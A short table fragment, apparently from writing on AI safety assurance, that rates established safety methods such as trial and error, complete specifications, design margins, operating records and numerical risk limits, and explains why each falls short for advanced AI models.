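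| Trial and error | Needs adaptation | It suits only failures that society can recover from |
| A complete specification of correct behaviour | Lacks a necessary condition | Nobody can list the right actions for an agent that must invent new ones |
| Safety margins calculated from the design | Lack a necessary condition | No theory predicts a model's behaviour accurately from its design and training |
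| Proof of safety from a long operating record | Lacks a necessary condition | Developers replace models before a long record exists, and a catastrophe may allow no second try |
| A numerical limit on the risk of global catastrophe, checked by calculation | Lacks a necessary condition | Nobody can verify the estimate well enough to show that a system meets the limit |
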